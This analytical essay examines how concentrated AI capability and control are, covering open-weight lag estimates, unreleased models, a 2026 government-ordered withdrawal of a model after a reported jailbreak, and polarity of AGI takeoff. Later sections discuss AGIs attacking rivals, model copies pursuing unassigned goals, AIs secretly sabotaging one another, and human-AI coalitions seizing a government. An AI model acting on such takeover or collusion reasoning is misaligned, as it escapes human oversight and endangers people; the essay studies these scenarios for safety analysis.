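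Task length gives a more realistic illustration. The research nonprofit METR scores a model by how long humans take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the frontier's task length double every seven months, as METR found. They estimate that each year hardware improves 1.36-fold per dollar, algorithms improve 2.8-fold, and frontier developers triple their investment. The frontier's effective compute therefore grows about 11-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows 3.8-fold from better hardware and algorithms alone. As a result, the meek developer's task length follows the same path as the frontier's at 0.55 times the speed.

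With these constants, the frontier model reaches 37-hour tasks after five years and the meek model reaches 2.6-hour tasks. They succeed on 96% and 69% of one-hour tasks, respectively. After ten years, the frontier model reaches tasks of about 14,000 hours and the meek model 67 hours, but both succeed on at least 97% of one-hour tasks. The paper presents these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. An analyst could use the same assumptions to report either a vast lead or near-equality, depending on whether they compare task length or success on one-hour tasks.

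### What the classification leaves out

The theorems describe the distant future, and a gap on a meek metric that starts at zero has to widen before it can close. Anyone making a decision in year 5 of the worked example faces a large gap, whatever happens by year 50. The paper accepts that convergence may be slow enough that the world looks "mighty" for a substantial time.

Some rewards depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader in the worked example still wins in year 50, by 0.004. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such cases because the reward depends on several developers' capabilities, not on one developer's compute. A decisive strategic advantage also depends on opponents, so a small difference in score is weak evidence that no developer could have such an advantage.

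The model also assumes that everyone shares in better hardware and algorithms, but a leader may keep its discoveries secret. Bounded metrics still converge as long as some progress is shared, though secrecy can greatly delay this. If the follower's compute in the worked example grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the score difference in year 20 is 0.43 instead of 0.10, and in year 50 it is still 0.13. However, frontier spending may stop growing exponentially if revenue doesn't keep up, and the gap in compute might then shrink too.

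A metric with no upper limit may still level off in practice. The paper extends its framework to inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a problem. Tasks have no maximum length, but so far, giving a model more inference compute has brought sharply diminishing returns in the length of the tasks it can complete. The classification therefore applies to the curve that relates performance to compute, which people have to estimate from limited data.

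The choice of metric matters for policy. Restricting a rival country's access to advanced chips can preserve a lasting gap if the important capabilities are unbounded, but it only delays the rival if they are bounded and its effective compute keeps growing at all. If a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably guide a novice through some procedure, developers with small budgets may eventually build such a model too. But the number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no obvious ceiling, and a frontier developer might keep its lead on that measure.

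### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run. Because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, people often use the same figures for the gap between China and the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a capability index and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

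The lag grows by a day for every day without a new open-weight leader. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed between then and 3 December. Estimates made on release days are therefore lower than estimates averaged over time. Kimi was also 31 points below Fable 5.2 on 3 December. The lag measures how long ago Anthropic passed 337, not how long open-weight developers will take to gain those 31 points.

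Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best model overall, on average, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, and the average score difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Epoch kept the same models and tests but required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

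The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch also mentions evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers may work harder to raise scores on public ones. If so, public tests overstate how well these models handle unfamiliar problems, and private tests are the better guide.

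The lag also varies with the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists research that estimates it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier evaluations. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest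 closed American models. The two assessments are compatible because models can improve a lot in a few months. AISI had observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, in two closed models.

The gap over the same period looks different when measured by score. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports estimates by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which advocates open models. Mozilla estimated that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by half a point that August and by almost nothing in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1. The lead later widened to 3.3 points. By Raschka's method, however, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro was on 3 December 2026. Mozilla and Raschka used different tests, so their figures don't strictly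 contradict each other, but the claim that R1 closed the gap depends on measuring the gap by score.

Projections depend even more on the metric. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla used METR's task lengths in September 2026 to estimate that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. It also estimated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. In June 2026, *Prediction*, by the software engineer Jamie Dborin, extended the trend of a different index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. *Prediction* also noted that the average lag over 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months.

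The lag has been fairly stable over the longer run. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months on average. A fixed-budget developer that started level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and advanced at 0.55 times the frontier's speed would now be about 20 months behind. Open-weight developers have stayed much closer to the frontier than that, so they are not "meek" in the sense of the theorems. They have done so partly because their budgets have grown. By Epoch's estimates, the Chinese open-weight model Yi-34B took 6.1 × 10^23 operations to train in 2023, and Kimi K2.5 took nearly ten times as many. Their success is therefore little evidence of what a developer with a constant budget could achieve.

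These figures describe the best open-weight models on suitable hardware, but many people who download a model cannot run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla's report put the best open model that fits on a single server 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics processor 23 points below. A university department with one server is therefore well over four months behind.

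Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Some Chinese companies sell access to models without publishing the weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen 3.6 Plus. That model's ECI is 149.1, below the 151.6 of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, so leaving it out doesn't change the top Chinese score, but it would if the best Chinese model were closed. American companies lead overall, yet Raschka's figures for Kimi and Ergo put American open-weight developers about three months behind Chinese ones, so comparing only open-weight models can reverse the gap between the two countries.

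### What unreleased models do to the measurements

All these estimates rely on models that outsiders can test. But the reporter Madison Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, an Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The article also reports that employees are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies.

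What matters for the public lag is how long each developer holds its models back. Suppose a leader releases its models six months after finishing them and a follower one month after. If the follower's release matches a model that the leader released three months earlier, the public lag is three months. But the leader finished its model nine months before the follower's release, and the follower finished one month before it, so the true lag is eight months. In general,

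true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the delays are reversed, so that the leader waits one month and the follower six, the gap is minus two months, meaning the supposed follower reached that level first.

Such delays can be as long as the measured lags. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on holding back the model Mythos from February to June 2026. He wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If a rival had finished an equally good model in September and released it immediately, the lag measured from release dates would have been three months, while the true lag was at least seven. Amodei's remark concerns the commercial lead. A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research, and may extend its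 lead in capability that way.

Changes in release policy can also produce false trends. If the leading companies stopped releasing frontier models, open-weight models would catch up with their last public models within months and then pass them. Every index would show capability spreading, even though the companies' internal lead might be growing. Epoch AI names unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low, and Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares before public models did.

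Developers could publish measurements of their internal models without releasing them, and two have begun to. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when loss fell to about 0.76. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph includes an internal model ahead of the newest public one. Pachocki proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

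Loss is hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measured it on its own internal code, and companies also differ in their training data and in how they split text into tokens. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems. By Kaplan's figures, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, ranking models by loss would wrongly put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ahead of its reasoning model o3. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, 0.876 against 0.902, but it scores only 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, while o3 scores 149.

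No model can predict text perfectly, so there is a lowest possible loss, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, loss is a weak measure of the gap between companies, because their losses could converge while the difference in what their models can do grows.

Independent evaluators can see more, but companies limit what evaluators may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

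## Who develops AI, who provides it and who controls it

Whoever makes the best model leads in capability, but other companies may run the model and customers may decide what it works on. Barnett's October 2024 post therefore separates three dimensions of concentration in AI that he thinks people often conflate: development, provision and control.

*Development* means making cutting-edge models. It is concentrated if a handful of companies or governments produce most of the state-of-the-art models or most of the significant innovations, and diffuse if many organisations contribute. Barnett suggests measuring concentration by the top developers' share of the market or of technical contributions, using computing resources, revenue or research breakthroughs. The result can depend on which measure is used. For example, a laboratory that publishes its models' weights may account for many breakthroughs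 while other companies earn most of the revenue from running those models, so revenue partly measures provision.

*Provision* means running models as a service. It is concentrated if a few companies with vast infrastructure run nearly all models, regardless of who trained them. In Barnett's example of diffuse provision, a few developers license their models to many companies, which host them on their own servers and sell access to the public.

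*Control* is the power to decide what AI systems do. In Barnett's most concentrated case, every major AI system obeys the direct orders of the US president. In his most diffuse case, billions of people each decide what AI does for them, by renting it for particular tasks or typing into a chat window. He also counts control as diffuse if billions of AI agents each pursue their own objectives, so control can be diffuse even if no human has any. This dimension matters most to his view of AI risk, because he thinks all powerful AIs could act as one misaligned agent only if control were highly concentrated.

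### Barnett's reading in 2024 and what has changed

In 2024, Barnett saw "clear indications" that AI development was becoming concentrated, and "moderately strong evidence" that provision was consolidating as larger companies built vast infrastructure. He thought control was more diffuse because many users probably had substantial power over how AI was applied.

His view of AI development still holds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in advanced models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, although several other American and Chinese companies develop frontier models.

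Who provides a model now depends heavily on whether it is closed or open-weight. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counts three major providers of AI to businesses in April 2026, the same three companies that lead in development. Open-weight models have far more hosts. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, lists publicly accessible services that run at least one of twelve model families, some closed and some open-weight. It has 13 entries for developers that sell access to their own models, 11 for the largest cloud companies and 32 for smaller platforms that rent out graphics processors on demand. The counts don't show how much work each host handles, and one large cloud company may serve more customers than all 32 smaller platforms.

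Users still decide what most AI systems do day to day. The main change in who controls AI since 2024 is that the US government has shown it can make a company withdraw a frontier model within hours.

### Whether the three can vary independently

Barnett claims that each dimension can vary independently of the others. If each can be in few hands or many, there are eight possible combinations. Six of them are informative:

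| Development | Provision | Control | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Few | A company stops releasing its best model and runs it only for its own research. |
| Few | Few | Many | Three companies train closed models and run them with the help of a few large clouds, while hundreds of millions of people choose the tasks. |
| Few | Many | Many | Five laboratories publish their models' weights, and dozens of independent hosts sell access to anyone who pays. |
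| Few | Many | Few | A defence ministry licenses one laboratory's model to twenty contractors, and each runs it in its own data centre on tasks that the ministry assigns. |
| Many | Few | Many | Hundreds of universities and firms train specialised models, but nearly all of them run on three companies' clouds. |
| Many | Many | Few | In wartime, a law requires every laboratory and data centre to work on the government's priorities. |

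All six are possible, so nobody can deduce one dimension from another by logic alone. But a developer's choices can affect all three. A developer that keeps its model's weights secret also chooses who may host the model and on what terms, a choice it gives up if it publishes them.

In the market for open-weight models, a few developers make models that many companies host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) describes independent companies serving the same models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, at different prices and speeds and with different safety filters. Some hosts also round off a model's parameters to save memory, which can change its answers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that hosts of the same model can differ so much in quality and availability that price is a poor guide to choosing one. In live tests, the paper's software moved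 work from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that had passed its quality checks. Customers who can switch like this depend much less on any one host.

Even people who run models on their own computers may depend on a few companies. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) studied llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. It found that the company Hugging Face has a dominant position because it distributes the models, provides tools to convert their files and is built into the download settings of other programs. Hugging Face can therefore affect which models people can easily get, even when it doesn't run them.

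### The dependence objection

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the three dimensions depend on one another. The commenter argued that if either development or provision is concentrated, the few companies involved can easily cut off everyone else's access during takeoff, and expected them to do so. If both are diffuse, the commenter argued, control must be diffuse too. The commenter also asked how anyone could control AI without access to the hardware and software, and what would stop someone with that access from controlling it.

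The wartime case shows that control of AI can be concentrated even when many organizations develop and provide it. A government can use the law to direct many laboratories and hosts without owning any of them. A single buyer could have similar control if it paid for most of the world's AI work.

The claim about cutting off access is harder to answer. Barnett replied that people gain control of an AI by renting it. He compared this with renting a server from Amazon, which has "the final say" in a conflict because it hosts the machine. But Amazon depends on revenue from its customers and cannot feasibly use all its servers itself, so it lets them run almost any software they like. Barnett added that contracts and law could in future protect people who rent AI, much as they protect people with bank accounts. A host that broke its obligations might face severe consequences, and the AIs might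 resist.

The argument from revenue depends on what else the company could do with its computers. If it earns $5 by renting out a chip for an hour, and using that hour for its own AI research is worth $3, it will rent out the chip. If better AI raises the value of that research to $12, the company gives up $7 for every hour it rents out. It may still need revenue from customers to pay for electricity and new chips, so it might keep only some of its capacity for itself. But in-house research might become much more valuable during takeoff, so Amazon's present behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI company would do then.

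A company can also favour itself without cutting off anyone's access. *The Inference Bottleneck* models a provider that sells AI to application developers and competes with them with its own application. Such a provider can disadvantage its rivals without raising its prices, for example by giving them slower service or keeping the best features for higher tiers. It has less incentive to do this if customers can easily switch providers. But many businesses have built their data and tools around one provider, so they may depend on it even when the market has several providers.

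Barnett's comparisons with servers and bank accounts also leave out what a customer can take to another provider. Someone who leaves Amazon can copy their software to another company's server, and a bank that closes an account has to return the money. A customer who loses access to a closed model can keep their prompts and records but not the model. The comparisons work better for open-weight models, because the customer can take the same weights to another host.

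Contracts could protect customers, as Barnett suggests, but current terms of service give providers a lot of discretion. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can slow, suspend or end access for an organisation that breaks its usage policy, but has not published all its criteria or documented an appeal process. OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model, but the notice period varies.

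### Practical control and final say

Barnett's reply uses both *practical control*, the ability to direct what an AI does from day to day, and *final say*, the ability to override or withdraw someone else's practical control in a conflict. An employee who uses an AI model to write software has practical control over that work, but the employer, the host, the developer and the government may each be able to stop it.

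With these terms, Barnett and the commenter can both be right, because millions of users can have practical control while one company has the final say. Concentrated development or provision does often give a few companies the power to cut people off, as the commenter says. But a company may go for years without using that power, and Barnett is right that we can't infer from it who directs the work in the meantime.

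Barnett conceded that people can be wrong about who controls AI. They might think control is decentralised when centralised development or provision has left the real power with a few actors. He also suggested that governments may have been in control all along, since they could pass laws to nationalise AI. But he considered such cases mistakes about who is "really in control", not flaws in his three dimensions.

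That defence preserves his definitions, but it makes control difficult to measure. If whoever has the final say is always "really in control", usage is very weak evidence of control, and Barnett's 2024 reading relied on usage. It is better to measure practical control and final say separately, so that Barnett's reading can be correct about practical control without implying anything about who would win a conflict.

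Having the final say can also mean either the power to stop an AI or the power to redirect it. An electricity company can shut down a data centre, but it cannot tell the AI there what to write. A developer can usually do more. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) explains that the vendor decides which version of a model a given name refers to, whether to send a request to a different model, and which tools and filters are active. The vendor can therefore change what an AI does even when the customer's instructions stay the same. Companies would need only the power to stop a service to cut off access, as the commenter predicts, but they would need the power to redirect it to use everyone's AI for their own purposes.

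### Before the June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 was released to the public. Its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

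Anthropic alone developed Fable 5, but customers could use it through several other companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered it through its own service, Bedrock, and through a platform that Anthropic operated on AWS (AWS, 2026). Google and Microsoft also hosted it.

GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, on terms that gave many people practical but limited control over the model. Businesses could use it only after an administrator turned it on. Programmers could then choose their own tasks, but Anthropic kept their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days so that its filters could detect abuse.

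Amazon then helped trigger the withdrawal. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the model with senior officials. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. Amazon could have stopped offering Fable 5 on its own cloud, but that would not have removed it from Google's or Microsoft's.

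*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, in which the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Up to that point, Anthropic could still decide whether to continue the service.

### During the withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

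The order applied to foreigners and did not prohibit American customers from using the models. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure that it complied, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down.

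Having many hosts did not protect customers. The government wrote to Anthropic, and Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 the same day. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) calls the episode a legally required withdrawal that "the provider cannot fix". Using two hosts can help a customer prepare for an ordinary outage, but not for an order that makes the developer withdraw its model from both.

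The government had the final say over access in practice, although its legal authority was doubtful. As Rozenshtein notes, export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to American software over the internet, and this was the first time the government had enforced them to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code, and considers it a stretch to treat this as releasing the model's technology to them. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Anthropic had complied within hours, and access returned about a week after the lawsuit, following negotiations.

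In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked what criteria would restore public access and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He could now decide who had access to Mythos 5, a more selective power than shutting it down. There is no sign that he chose what those organisations used it for.

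### After the withdrawal

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return*, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

When the service returned, Anthropic had added a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and it sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers had regained practical control of Fable 5, but over a somewhat narrower range of tasks.

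| Period in 2026 | Who had practical control | Who used or held the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Customers, within Anthropic's limits | Anthropic, which refused to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 12–26 June | No customers | The Commerce Department |
| 26–30 June | Approved US institutions, for Mythos 5 only | The Commerce Department, which could change the list |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide for Fable 5, and approved organisations for Mythos 5 | Anthropic from day to day, and the government if it intervened again |

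The first row shows what people could see at the time. The government probably had the same power on 9 June as on 12 June, but had not yet used it. Barnett allowed for this kind of mistake about control, although in this case the government did not need to nationalise anything or pass a new law.

The episode supports part of the dependence objection, because concentrated development gave the government a single company to pressure. But it does not support the prediction that AI companies will cut off their customers for their own advantage. Anthropic resisted the withdrawal, apologised to its customers and worked to restore access, as Barnett would expect of a company that depends on its customers for revenue.

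The government's influence extended to other developers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress considers this a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

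Trump's AI framework leaves out open models, Axios reports in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A government can order hosts within its territory to stop running an open-weight model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded elsewhere. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

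Whoever has the final say over a model also cannot always control access to its abilities, because other models may have them too. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Withdrawing Fable 5 took a very capable model off the market, but other models still had the ability that had alarmed officials.

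Open weights do not give everyone practical control either. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studied people in China who were losing AI companions during a change in regulation. Some tried to rebuild them from saved records. Those who used another hosted model still depended on its provider, and running a model locally required equipment and technical skill. One person advised to rebuild locally replied, "I do not have a computer." People who can run an open-weight model still rely on its developer for the next version, and *Sovereign by necessity* warns that China could restrict future generations of its companies' models.

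## Who counts as one actor, and when

The history of Fable 5's withdrawal treats Anthropic, the Commerce Department and "customers" as single actors, although each consists of many people who could have disagreed. Every claim about concentration requires the same kind of choice, because the number of holders depends on what counts as one.

### Unipolar and multipolar

Writers on AI often borrow two words from international relations. A world is *unipolar* if it has one centre of power and *multipolar* if it has several. Leo and Pablo (2021) explain in a wiki entry on polarity that scholars of international relations call a world with two centres "bipolar" and reserve "multipolar" for more than two, but some writers use "multipolar" for any world that isn't unipolar. If only the United States and China had powerful AI, the world would be bipolar in the strict usage and multipolar in the loose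 one.

In international relations, the centres of power are usually states. With AI, they could also be firms, trained models, running copies of a model, or users. An online poll about which variables matter most for AI strategy defined polarity by whether one organisation or many would privately control AI with very large effects on the world. It also listed cases that this definition leaves unclear. The organisations might all belong to one political bloc. The humans might form a single faction while the AIs formed several, or the reverse. The world might also move from one arrangement to another, so people would have to decide which period was crucial.

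Suppose ten American laboratories compete for customers and nobody else has powerful AI. The world is multipolar if we count firms and unipolar if we count political blocs. Counting firms is better for predicting prices, but counting blocs is better for predicting a war, because a government can direct its own companies in wartime.

Suppose thirty rival states each run copies of one model, and the copies share a goal that no state gave them. An analyst who counted states would see a balance of power among thirty actors, but if the copies ever acted on that goal, they would act as a single actor. In the opposite case, a world government has no human rivals but runs three AI systems that secretly sabotage one another, so it still faces a conflict among three parties.

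A single imaginary world can give five different counts:

| Unit | Number | What the count helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| States with frontier AI | 2 | Whether one government could dictate terms to the rest |
| Firms that sell it | 8 | Prices, and how easily customers can switch |
| Separately trained models | 5, because three firms license another's | How many systems would share a flaw from training |
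| Running copies | 40 million | How much work AI can do |
| Users | 900 million | How many different tasks people set for AI |

The most useful unit to count is the group that would act together on the matter in question, so the same people can be one actor for some purposes and many for others. In June 2026, for example, the US government could decide who had access to US AI companies' newest models. This made the companies close to a single actor on access, though they still competed for customers.

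### Whether AIs that cooperate count as one

Two participants in a forum discussion disagreed about whether takeoff would be unipolar, then found that they meant different things by the word. One thought it more likely than not that a single AI or group of copies would be far ahead, or at least that the leading AIs would have values similar enough to avoid any serious failure of cooperation. The other called a world multipolar if its agents' values differed in non-trivial ways, and thought that even small differences in training data could cause this, since humans have nearly the same brains and still want different things.

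The first participant replied that people care about polarity mainly because they worry about conflict, and proposed calling a world multipolar only if conflict between its agents is a significant possibility. This participant also agreed that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not if differences in values were enough for a world to count as multipolar, so most of the disagreement had been about what "multipolar" means.

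Under the values test, the number of actors depends on how closely someone looks. The United States usually counts as one actor, though its 330 million people have different values, and even one person has conflicting wishes. The conflict test avoids this problem, but applying it requires first forecasting who might fight. It also makes the claim that unipolar worlds are peaceful nearly true by definition.

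In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count each superintelligence as one actor, regardless of which firm or state built it. They call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do. They also use "AGI" more narrowly than most writers, to mean a general AI that plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself. Their model covers only AGIs that pursue their own goals, so it would not apply to a government that firmly controlled the world's only three superintelligences.

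In the simplest version, the first AGI attacks and the second defends itself. The outcome is unipolar if

AT < LT + DT

AT is the time the first AGI needs to plan and carry out an attack, LT is how far the second AGI lags behind, and DT is the time the second needs to set up a defence.

Suppose the first AGI appears on day 0 and the second on day 15, and each needs 20 days before it can start on an attack or a defence. If an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 3, the first AGI attacks on day 30. The second would not have a defence until day 38, so it loses permanently. If an attack takes 30 days instead, it comes on day 50, when the defence is already in place. The initial 20 days delay both AGIs equally, so they don't affect the outcome.

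In both versions, there are two AGIs on day 29. With the faster attack, only one has any power from day 30 onwards. A forecast that takeoff will be multipolar and a forecast that its outcome will be unipolar can therefore both be right, because they are about different periods.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AGIs will not avoid conflict by bargaining, because an AGI would have reasons to bluff about its strength and a leading AGI could not credibly promise never to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think lasting agreements between AGIs would make multipolar outcomes more likely, since several AGIs would survive. The same agreements would make the world more unipolar by the conflict test from the forum discussion.

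### Many actors running one kind of AI

The number of actors does not determine how similar their AIs are. *Homogeneity*, another entry in the poll, quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who calls a takeoff *homogeneous* if there is only one AI or many copies of the same AI, and *heterogeneous* if there are many AIs that developers trained in very different ways. Hubinger is most interested in whether the AIs are alike in alignment, meaning how well their goals match what humans intend.

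If fifty countries license the same model, takeoff is multipolar and homogeneous. Takeoff is heterogeneous if one company has the only powerful AI but trains fifty very different systems, though it is still unipolar when actors are counted by organisation.

Hubinger expects a fairly homogeneous takeoff, largely for economic reasons. Training a frontier model costs far more than running a copy of it, so most organisations will buy or license a model. Those that train their own will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Early AI systems may also help build later ones, which could then inherit the early systems' alignment, good or bad.

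One objection is that people should always specify what is homogeneous. Developers may use similar algorithms but *fine-tune* (further train) their models on different data for different tasks, which could give the models different goals. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly points it to a task and is unlikely to change whether it is aligned. Another objection is that similar agents can still fight, as humans do. Two copies of a model working for a buyer and a seller would bargain for different prices.

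Homogeneity also affects how much safer it is to have many AGIs than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. They would rather have many AGIs than one, because about a tenth of a large population would then be aligned. If there are fifty AGIs and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If all fifty are copies of one model, the probability is 10%, the same as for a single AGI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that variety also has a disadvantage, because a method that aligns one AGI may not work on the others.

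### Coalitions and collectives

Ngo's misaligned coalitions of humans and AIs do not have to match firms or models. If three employees and 10,000 copies of their company's model try to seize a government, they form one coalition. The company's other employees and the model's other copies are outside it.

Ngo thinks it matters little who is in charge because a person who misuses an AI agent gives it a goal to pursue by itself. From then on, the agent behaves much like an AI that adopted the same goal without being told. Many defences also work in both cases. For example, a method for finding a hidden trigger that a saboteur planted in a model may also find a model that is waiting for the right moment to change its behaviour.

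The coalition is less useful as a unit for measuring concentration. It exists only once its members are trying to take power, so nobody can count coalitions before then. People may also disagree about which attempts are illegitimate.

A group of AIs can also matter without trying to take power. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

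Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think costs favour this arrangement, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. They also pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. That point is now out of date, since the best models often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but the cost argument does not depend on it.

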